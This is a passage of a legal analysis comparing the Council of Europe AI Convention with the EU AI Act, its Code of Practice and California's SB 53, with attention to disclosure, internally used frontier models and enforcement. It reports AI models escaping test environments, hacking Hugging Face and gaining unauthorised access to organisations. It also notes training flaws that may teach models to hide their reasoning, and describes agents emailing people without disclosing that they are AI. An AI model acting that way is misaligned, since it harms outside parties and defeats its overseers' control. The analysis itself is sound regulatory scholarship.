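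The AI Act's exceptions are also narrower. A provider need not give notice if the use of AI would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person in the circumstances. Systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime are also exempt, unless the public uses them to report crimes. These exceptions closely match the two examples in the Convention's commentary, but the AI Act allows only these two, whereas a Party to the Convention could add others.

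Like Article 15(2), Article 50(1) covers only people who interact with an AI system, so it would not have helped Elena either. It also would not have changed much for Adam Raine, who knew that ChatGPT was an AI system.

The treaty is also looser on labelling. For the AI-generated content that Article 8 covers, the drafters mention labels and watermarks, if these are available and proven to work (para. 59). The AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect, as far as technically feasible. The EU gave systems already on the market before August 2026 until 2 December to comply. Those who use AI to create deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial, as must those who use it to produce some text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

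### Agents that write to strangers

Bernard and Hendrix note that OpenAI began rolling out Dots, its system of autonomous AI agents, in ChatGPT at the start of October 2026. If a personal agent sends email for its user, the user knows that the agent is AI, but the recipients may not.

Suppose a man in Vienna asks an agent of this kind to buy a second-hand piano. The agent emails a woman who is selling one, and they exchange six messages about the price. The agent's messages come from the man's address and end with his name. The seller believes she is dealing with a human, but she is interacting with an AI system. Article 15(2) seems to be meant for people in her position, since its purpose is to prevent manipulation and deception.

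Small changes to the facts make the case harder. If she never answers the first email, it is doubtful that she has interacted with the agent. If the man reads and approves each message before the agent sends it, she is arguably dealing with him, as she would be if he had used a translation program. He might also object that notice would defeat the purpose of using an agent, because a seller who knows she is bargaining with a machine will hold out for more. The drafters accepted that kind of argument for law enforcement. It is much less convincing from a buyer who benefits from the seller's mistake, but a government could still decide that notice was not "appropriate for the context".

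Under the AI Act, the answer depends on whether the agent is "intended to interact directly with natural persons" other than its user. OpenAI could argue that a Dot interacts only with its user and sends messages for him. That argument seems weak for an agent that conducts a correspondence on its own. If Article 50(1) applies, OpenAI must design the agent so that the seller is informed that they are dealing with an AI system. A line at the top of the first email would be enough.

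The man has no such duty. Article 50(1) binds only providers, and the Act defines deployers as those who use an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. He could delete the line without breaking the Act if the software let him. The machine-readable mark might not help the seller either, because watermarks work poorly in short texts and her email program may not check for one.

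A Party that wanted to protect her could require providers to add the notice after the user's last edit, and to put a standard marker in each email's technical header so that the recipient's program could display a warning. These measures would go beyond what Article 15(2) clearly requires. They would also disadvantage users, since some recipients would ignore or filter out messages they knew came from an agent.

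## A model used only inside the company that built it

Article 15 helps people who deal with an AI system, and developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. Neither provides much information about a model that only the developer's own staff can use. Such models may be the most capable. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The Convention may not apply to these models, because Article 3(3) exempts some research and development.

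### The model behind the topology papers

OpenAI has published six papers, dated 4 December 2026, on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. The conjecture is that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, so a single exception refutes it. Proof-checking software has accepted OpenAI's proof that an exception exists, and the papers argue that whole families of exceptions exist. OpenAI attributes the papers to an unnamed internal model, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

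OpenAI documented the mathematics carefully. It published the checked proof, written in a language called Lean, and a note listing the results in the papers that the proof does not cover. A mathematician can find out exactly what the computer checked and which axioms the proof relies on. The release has no similar documentation of the model. It does not name the model or include any safety test results.

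OpenAI does not appear to have published such results elsewhere, though it is hard to be sure without a name for the model. *OpenAI Releases 722 Math Manuscripts From Hidden Model* (Marchetti, 2026) reports that in October the company released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, which could be the same model or an earlier one. OpenAI may also have told the Californian authorities more than it has told the public, because state law requires large developers to send them summaries of the risks from internal use.

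OpenAI has published more about its methods. Its post of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, distinguishes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, and during internal deployment it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the post, adds that training takes place without an internet connection, that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

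On 3 December, the day before the date on the papers, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) described fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal deployment, and adversarial audits. Readers can guess from these posts how OpenAI tested the topology model, but not what it found.

OpenAI has previously said more about an unreleased model. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. At that threshold, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards even for models the company does not plan to release. The system card for GPT-6 Astra followed in September.

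OpenAI also favours more documentation at this stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). If OpenAI follows its own advice, it already has this documentation for the topology model and could publish a version of it.

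### What Anthropic reported about Model 2

Anthropic has published much more about a model of this kind. Its 186-page August Risk Report disclosed a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic calls it Model 2 and has no plans to release it.

In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and evaluates as part of its "standard R&D process". It also disclosed that its staff use Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for work such as coding. Article 3(3) is hard to apply here because the same model is both a research project and a working tool.

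The Risk Report covers the four dangers in Anthropic's safety framework, from chemical and biological weapons to automated research. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the report, notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less sure of it, because models now score too well on its best tests for the results to show differences between them. Anthropic raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", and explained in a later system card that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

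Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. He suggests that Anthropic might be holding Model 2 back because it is specialised for internal tasks, or because it is too capable or dangerous to release.

Anthropic also disclosed mistakes in training. According to a news report on the trading platform Webull, the written reasoning of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 accidentally leaked into the reward calculation in at least 2.7% of training episodes. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing.

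In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic said that these reports go beyond system cards by assessing its security controls and safeguards as well as its models. That makes them better suited to assessing internal use, where the danger depends largely on what a model can access. In an April report on a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could misuse that access on its own initiative. The company redacted passages that could help attackers or reveal commercial secrets, but planned to show them to some external reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate.

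The evidence in Anthropic's risk reports is sometimes thin, though. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, found that Anthropic had based its conclusion about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The reports can also come out months after the events they cover. The August edition covers events up to 15 July, and the next may not come out for six months. If staff began using a more capable model on 16 July, the public might not read about it until mid-February 2027, unless Anthropic disclosed it sooner.

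Even so, outsiders know roughly what Anthropic's staff use Model 2 for, which dangers the company considered and how it rates them. They know none of this about the topology model, because its developer chose not to publish this information.

### What Article 3(3) exempts

Under Article 3(3), the Convention does not apply to research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless a developer carries out testing or similar activities in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In its commentary, the Council of Europe reads this to mean that the exemption applies only if the system is not available for use and the testing could not interfere in this way (para. 33).

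It should be enough that a test could violate somebody's privacy. The word "and" can't mean that a test must threaten human rights, democracy and the rule of law all at once, because Article 3(1) defines the scope of the whole treaty with the same phrase, and paragraph 25 of the commentary restates it with "or".

Exempt research is still subject to other law. Under paragraph 33, developers are expected to respect human rights law, domestic law and the ethical and professional standards of science. Under paragraph 35, the exemption also does not affect Article 13 of the treaty, which encourages governments to set up supervised environments for testing AI, or Article 25(2), on the exchange of information between Parties.

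### Available to whom?

The treaty does not specify who must be able to use a system before it counts as available. On a narrow reading, a developer makes a system available only by offering it to outsiders, so use by the developer's own staff and internal agents is still research. On a broad reading, a system is available once people use it for a company's daily work.

The wording gives some support to both readings. The French version has the same gap as the English. Under the EU's AI Act, a company can put a system into service by using it itself. The drafters list the Act among the texts they took into account (para. 7) but did not borrow that language, which slightly favours the narrow reading. The word "yet" favours the other reading, because it suggests a system on its way to release, which Model 2 is not. But the drafters left "yet" out when they restated the exemption in paragraph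 33, so it is weak evidence.

The words "research and development activities" matter more, because Article 3(3) exempts a kind of activity, and a company can do many other things with an unreleased model. If OpenAI's personnel department used the topology model to rank job applicants, it would be hiring people, not studying AI, so the exemption would not apply even if "available for use" meant available to outsiders. Proving theorems is research, but on topology rather than AI. This distinction matters little for the six papers, because the Convention covers only activities that could threaten people's rights, and proving a theorem about spheres does not.

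The treaty's purpose favours the wide reading. Its aim, under Article 1, is to make activities throughout the life of AI systems consistent with human rights, and the drafters chose this approach to cover every stage and future risks (para. 14). A defender of the narrow reading could answer that the drafters did not intend to regulate every aspect of AI or the technology itself (para. 12), and that researchers need room to experiment. The wide reading leaves that room, since it would cover only systems that a company has put to use.

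Paragraph 15 of the Council of Europe's commentary lists eight examples of activities in a system's life. The first four run from planning to testing, the fifth is supplying a system or making it available for use, and the last three are deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. The drafters paired supply with availability, so they seem to have had a transfer to somebody else in mind, as the narrow reading requires. But a model that staff rely on every day is surely in operation, and OpenAI calls this stage "internal deployment". The drafters added that the activities need not happen in order, so a company could operate a system without ever supplying it to anyone.

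On balance, the wide reading seems better for regular work and the narrow one for trials. But a government could arguably exempt all internal use, and no Party has had to decide yet because the treaty is not in force. If internal use counts, the testing that Article 16(2)(g) calls for before a system's first use would be due before staff start to rely on the system, possibly months before its release.

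### A sealed test, a coding model and a breach

Suppose a developer in a country that is a Party tests a new model's knowledge of biology on computers with no outside connection, using invented data. This test is exempt under both readings. If the developer used real patients' records instead, the test could interfere with their privacy even though nothing left the company. The quality of the sandbox also matters, because the exemption in Article 3(3) depends on how the developer carries out the test. Mills's sources said the most advanced models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. A sandbox that was adequate for an earlier model may therefore not be secure enough for tests of a newer one to remain exempt.

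A model that passes its tests might begin to write most of the company's code. Axios reported that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, so the company may already be close to this position. On the narrow reading, the exemption would cover the model's work on its own successor, which is plainly AI research, but probably not its work on the billing system. On the wide reading, the treaty would apply to both. A Party would then need measures for risks such as faulty or sabotaged code that exposes customers' conversations. It would also have to decide when a trial becomes daily work. Five engineers trying a model for a week are still experimenting, but a model that can change live systems without a person checking each step is clearly past the trial stage. A Party could base this decision on the model's access, which would be easier to check than the company's intentions.

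A test that reaches outside systems is easier to classify. OpenAI's post of 18 August mentions an incident in which one of its evaluations affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Mills attributes the hack to unreleased models. Both readings lead to the same result here, because the exemption ends when testing has the potential to interfere with human rights, whether or not the system is available. Breaking into a hosting company could expose its users' private data. Article 3(3) does not mention intent, and a breach is strong evidence that the test had such potential from the start, even if the developer meant to run a closed test and the breach was an accident.

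A Party would then have to treat the test like any other activity under the Convention, ensuring that someone is accountable for adverse impacts and adopting measures to assess and reduce the risk. It would not necessarily have to make the developer publish anything. OpenAI has published its own account of the Hugging Face incident, and its November post has a section on incident response and disclosure.

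### When the developer releases the model later

Under paragraph 34, a system that becomes available as a result of exempt research must "in principle" comply with the Convention, including in its design and development. The paragraph is only commentary, but it fits the treaty's text, because once a system is available for use, the exemption in Article 3(3) no longer applies and the treaty's duties cover the system's whole lifecycle.

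By 1 August 2026 OpenAI had used "an internal version of Astra, our next major model" to solve ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog. The warning about Astra's cyber capabilities followed later that month, and the system card came out in September. If OpenAI had done this in a country that was a Party and took the narrow reading, the treaty would not have applied to the August evaluations, provided they stayed contained, but it would have applied once the model was released. A regulator could then have asked for the August results as part of the documentation of risks, including any that OpenAI had left out of the card.

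A developer that expects to release a model therefore has a reason to keep good records from the beginning. It can't later repeat a test on an early version it has deleted, or reconstruct without records why it judged a risk acceptable. A Party could make this record-keeping a condition of release. But paragraph 34 applies too late to protect anyone the model puts at risk while it is still internal, and it doesn't give the public a right to see the earlier test results.

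It might also cover some models that a company never releases. If Model 2 wrote part of the training code for a later public model, that work was part of the public model's development, and a regulator could ask how Anthropic had checked the code. The regulator would find it harder to use this route to obtain Anthropic's tests of Model 2 for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

On the narrow reading, a developer could keep those tests outside the treaty permanently by never releasing the model. According to Mills, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use because they may be too dangerous to release. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If developers kept such models internal, the treaty would, under the narrow reading, stop applying to models just as they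 became more dangerous, which is a good reason for a Party to choose the wide reading.

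## The EU AI Act as the means of carrying out the treaty

The EU is the only signatory that has ratified the Convention. It will rely on the AI Act to carry out the treaty instead of writing a new law. The EU adopted this regulation in June 2024, before the treaty opened for signature. The Act already requires frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and document the results for a regulator, but these duties have little legal connection to the treaty.

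### The EU's declaration and Article 27(2)

The EU filed its Article 3(1)(b) declaration when it ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026. It will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. It will do this by implementing the AI Act, and other EU laws may contribute. The declaration's wording hardly changed from the draft in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025).

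The European Parliament consented to ratification on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its legislative record. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments and is separate from the Council of Europe, approved it on 21 April in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). Article 3 of the decision requires the EU to implement the Convention "exclusively through" the AI Act and other relevant EU law. Examples of that other law in the recitals include the rules on discrimination, data protection, online platforms, political advertising and defective products.

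No EU country has signed separately because, according to the decision, the EU has exclusive power to conclude the treaty. The Council of the European Union reasoned that the EU has this power because the treaty overlaps so much with the AI Act that joining it could affect common EU rules. The EU will ask for 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If the other Parties refuse, the Commission should propose letting the member states join alongside the EU.

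Under Article 27(2) of the Convention, Parties that are EU members must apply EU rules in their relations with each other, and so must other Parties to the extent that those rules bind them. If France and Germany were both Parties, France could not insist that Germany follow the treaty instead of the AI Act. No EU member state is a Party for now, because only the EU itself is joining. The clause could matter sooner for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which adopt much of the EU's market law through the European Economic Area.

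Under the clause, EU rules apply only "without prejudice to the object and purpose" of the Convention and to its full application with other Parties. If Japan became a Party and complained about the EU's implementation, the EU would have to show that the AI Act does what the treaty requires, not just that it had followed the Act. Stoyanova reads the clause as acknowledging a special relationship between the two texts and argues that lawyers should interpret each in light of the other.

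The declaration covers fewer activities than the Convention. The Convention applies to the whole life of an AI system, including design and testing, whereas the declaration mentions only marketing, supply and use. Developers run most of their catastrophic-risk evaluations before a system reaches any of those three stages. The EU still has to address risks from the earlier stages, because Article 3(1)(b) covers private activity in general and Article 34 forbids reservations that would narrow that coverage. But the EU has not clearly promised to apply Chapters II to VI to the earlier stages.

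The declaration also refers only to AI systems, while the AI Act regulates systems and models separately. A model such as GPT-6.2 Astra becomes a system once a company adds an interface and other components. The Act's rules on catastrophic risk apply to models, and neither the declaration nor the Council decision mentions these rules. They still seem to be part of how the EU carries out the treaty, because the EU is relying on the Act as a whole and a chatbot's risks depend largely on the model inside it, though a strict reader could conclude otherwise. But the EU did not single them out as its way of meeting any article of the Convention.

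### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation, including on training and evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models
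- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand it and comply with the Act
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the duties to document the model and inform other companies, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that could significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition therefore covers both risks from pathogens and risks to human rights, which the Convention and the companies' safety frameworks mostly treat separately.

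Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that make it a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which exceeds it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

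Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that stem from the model's development
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

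Article 55 of the EU AI Act is far more specific than Article 16 of the Convention, and it binds companies directly. Its duties apply to an American developer that puts its model on the EU market. But the article does not require anyone to publish test results.

It is less clear how the Act applies to models used only inside a company. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to recital 97, the duties for models should not apply to a provider's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and people's rights are not affected. Anthropic's Model 2 writes code for a company that sells software services, so it might not meet those conditions. But Anthropic could argue that it has never placed Model 2 on the market, and the recital does not make clear whether internal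 use alone would count as doing so.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, specifies much of what Article 55 leaves open about which risks a company should test for and when it should report. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies and civil society. It is voluntary, but the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to comply, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must show by other means that it meets them.

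The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination.

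That list is longer than some companies' own lists. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's framework does not track manipulation as a category. The Code requires both companies to define measurable risk tiers for these dangers too, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must then explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and may go ahead only if it is. These requirements come closer than the companies' public policies to stating in advance what would stop a release, although each company still chooses its own tiers.

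The Code requires a safety framework, which the company must confirm at least two weeks before releasing its first model with systemic risk. The company must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, and review the framework at least once a year. The framework must also state who in the company is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides these responsibilities into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Responsible staff must have enough money, people, information and computing power to do the job, so a company that named a safety officer but gave that person no access to the model would not comply.

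For each model, the company must also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time of release. The full report can be up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and has supplied an interim version. The report must describe the tests and their results, include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and justify the decision to release the model. It must also state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Readers of the Mythos 5.2 system card had to guess at these conditions. Companies generally have to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

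Outside evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, must test the model for the four named risks. A company can skip outside testing if its model is similar to, and no riskier than, one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. After release, it must give a suitable number of independent researchers free access to the model's most capable versions, including some with few safeguards. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is the sort of testing the Code requires. But the company usually chooses the evaluator, much as American companies will choose their auditors under the White House Accord.

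The deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or a breach of EU fundamental rights law. These deadlines apply to the first report, and the company can add details later.

The duty to report incidents is the part of the Code most relevant to the people whom Article 14 of the Convention is meant to help. Suppose a teenager in Ghent dies and his parents show the developer months of conversations in which its chatbot encouraged him. The developer must inform the AI Office within ten days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the model contributed to his death. The Code gives his parents no right to see that report.

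### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

The AI Office can see much more than the public. The table shows this for the main documents that a signatory must produce for a model with systemic risk.

| Document | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary of training content | The published summary | The published summary |
| Technical documentation | The documentation, on request | Nothing, unless the company chooses to publish |
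| Safety framework | An unredacted copy | A summary, if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Model Report | A full copy by release, or shortly after | A summary, on the same condition |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Copies or links, with the Model Report | Nothing, unless someone chooses to publish |
| Serious incident reports | A first report within 2 to 15 days | Nothing, unless someone chooses to publish |

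Business customers come somewhere in between. They receive the information they need to build on the model, but not the Model Report.

The training summary is the only item in the table that the Act itself requires every provider to publish. It also covers the subject on which system cards are weakest. Providers use the AI Office's template to list the main datasets and the most heavily used websites, which is more detailed than Anthropic's "public web pages". Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

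Signatories must publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as is necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A published summary of a Model Report must at least describe the results and safeguards in general terms. Signatories do not need to publish a summary if the model is no riskier than an earlier one.

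Outside researchers have found problems that companies missed, and hospitals and biosecurity agencies can't prepare for a danger they have not heard of. These are good reasons to normally publish a summary for a new frontier model. But the company makes the first judgment about whether publication is necessary, and it could argue that the public never needs a summary because the AI Office can assess the risk on its own. The Code does not give outsiders a procedure for challenging that judgment.

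The public also cannot easily obtain the full reports from the regulator. Article 78 of the Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information that authorities receive. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on how the Commission investigates these models, has a similar rule for documents the Commission obtains in formal proceedings. A journalist could ask for a Model Report under the EU's general law on access to documents, but that law has exceptions for public security and commercial interests.

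In an open letter to EU leaders, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories argue that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (reported in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The criticism is fair, since companies write the reports. The Commission has the legal power to check, but it has yet to show that it will use it.

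### The position at the end of 2026

Most of the important developers have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all publish safety frameworks and long reports on their new models. Google calls its report on Gemini 4 Argon a *Safety & Security Report*, which is almost the Code's own term. Outsiders can't check how closely these documents match the versions the AI Office holds. They also can't easily tell which parts the companies publish because of the Code, since the companies were issuing system cards before it existed.

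The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In the meantime, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with companies. These dialogues remain its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

If talking does not work, the AI Office can now require information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. The Commission can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Under the implementing regulation of July 2026, it can demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) and as much access as the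 company's own employees have. It can appoint independent experts, after considering any contracts they had with AI companies in the previous 12 months. In an emergency, the Commission can block a release before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement. On powers, at least, the AI Office should easily meet the requirements of Article 26 of the Convention.

Resources are more of a problem. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more staff. The office is also part of the Commission, which promotes Europe's AI industry, so another Party could question whether it is independent enough for Article 26.

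The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

The most serious inquiry concerns two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Uuk, the Commission has since asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed.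 With a working system of incident reports, it should already have had this information, at least for incidents that the Act covers.

Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. By 6 December, the Commission had not opened proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, or fined either company.

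A case may depend on the exemption for research and testing, which lawyers told Euronews could place both incidents outside the Act. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase probably refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, not to accidents. The Commission could answer that Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and that a company that cannot contain its tests has assessed those risks badly. That argument is stronger if the models involved were already on the market or intended for it.

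The Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 package of amendments to the AI Act, does not appear to have changed these duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists new bans on certain sexual content and a delay to the rules on high-risk systems, but no change to the duties for general-purpose models.

The delay to the high-risk rules matters more for the treaty because these rules cover uses such as hiring, credit and welfare benefits, which are the Convention's main concern. Most of the rules will now apply only from December 2027. If the Convention enters into force early in 2027, the EU will rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law to protect people like Elena for much of that year. The EU's rules on pathogens and rogue models, which the treaty never mentions, will already be fully in force.

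### Would the disclosures exist without the treaty?

The EU adopted its disclosure rules before it signed the Convention, so it was not carrying out a treaty obligation when it wrote them. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Convention opened for signature five weeks later. The Code followed in July 2025, ten months before the EU ratified the Convention. Companies would still have to send Model Reports to the EU if governments abandoned the Convention.

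The negotiations may have influenced each other, because they overlapped and the Commission represented the EU in the treaty talks. But any influence on the subject of frontier AI more likely ran from the Act to the treaty. The Convention's drafters listed the Act among the texts they took into account, and the EU had an interest in a treaty that its own law would already satisfy.

Once in force, the Convention could affect how judges read the Act. As far as the wording allows, EU courts interpret EU legislation in line with treaties that bind the EU. The Convention's research exemption, for instance, does not cover testing that could interfere with human rights, while the text of the Act's exemption has no such limit. If another breach like the one at Hugging Face happened after the Convention entered into force, the Commission could cite the Convention to argue for a narrow reading of the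 Act's exemption. If the court rejected that reading, the EU would have to rely on other law, such as its rules on hacking and data security, to cover what the Convention covers.

### If the EU repealed its systemic-risk duties

Suppose the Convention is in force and the EU, worried about falling behind the United States and China, repeals Article 55 but keeps the rest of the Act. Developers would no longer have to test for catastrophic risks or report on them in Europe, and the relevant chapter of the Code would lapse.

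Another Party could argue that this breaches the duty to manage risks in Article 16, since an engineered pathogen threatens the right to life and severity counts under Article 1(2). The remaining rules would not fill the gap, because the Act's rules for high-risk systems depend mainly on what a system is for, and companies do not market chatbots for making pathogens. The EU could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger, since the Commission names biological incidents and loss of control among the risks that its enforcement addresses. The EU also chose to apply Chapters II to VI to companies, and committed to doing so through the law it would now be weakening.

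The EU would reply that the Convention leaves the choice of measures to each Party. Article 16 does not mention general-purpose models, Model Reports or an AI Office. The EU could point instead to its laws on cybersecurity, dangerous pathogens and defective products, and to the companies' frameworks. The Convention also does not forbid a Party to lower its standards. Article 22 allows Parties to give more protection than the treaty requires, and the EU could describe Article 55 as extra protection that it was free to withdraw. The declaration is not much of an obstacle either. It refers to the AI Act but does not commit the EU to keeping any particular article, and the EU can amend the declaration at any time.

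The EU is right that it could replace Article 55 with something quite different, but its case is weaker if it puts nothing in its place. Laws against hacking and pathogens punish or restrict the people who misuse a model, but they do not require anyone to find out whether the model would help them. Article 16 of the Convention requires assessment as well as prevention. If companies stopped testing and no public body took over, the EU would have trouble naming a measure that identifies this risk. Repeal without a replacement would therefore probably breach the Convention.

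The EU could avoid the breach with weaker measures, however. It might negotiate voluntary commitments to keep testing, have the AI Office review them once a year, and treat the results as confidential. This would remove the fines, deadlines and compulsory Model Reports, but might still count as a measure under Article 16 of the Convention. If the EU instead kept Article 55 of the AI Act and dropped only the Code's provision on public summaries, a complaint would be even weaker, because Article 16 requires documentation but not publication.

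Even a clear breach might have few consequences, since the treaty has no court of its own. In *Intertanko* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice held that it can test EU legislation against a treaty only if the treaty's nature allows this and the relevant provisions are unconditional and sufficiently precise. The AI convention's use of terms such as "adequate", "where appropriate" and "graduated and differentiated" would make it very difficult to show that its provisions meet this test.

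## California and New York: disclosure laws outside the treaty

The United States has signed the Convention but not ratified it, so no American law implements it. Two states have passed laws that address catastrophic AI risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws name the mass harms that the treaty leaves out and bind companies directly.

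### Whom SB 53 covers

AGORA (2025), an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the whole Act under the title *California SB 53 September 2025*. Four definitions determine its reach:

- Catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.
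- Frontier model: a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations.
- Frontier developer: anyone who has trained such a model or begun to.
- Large frontier developer: a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

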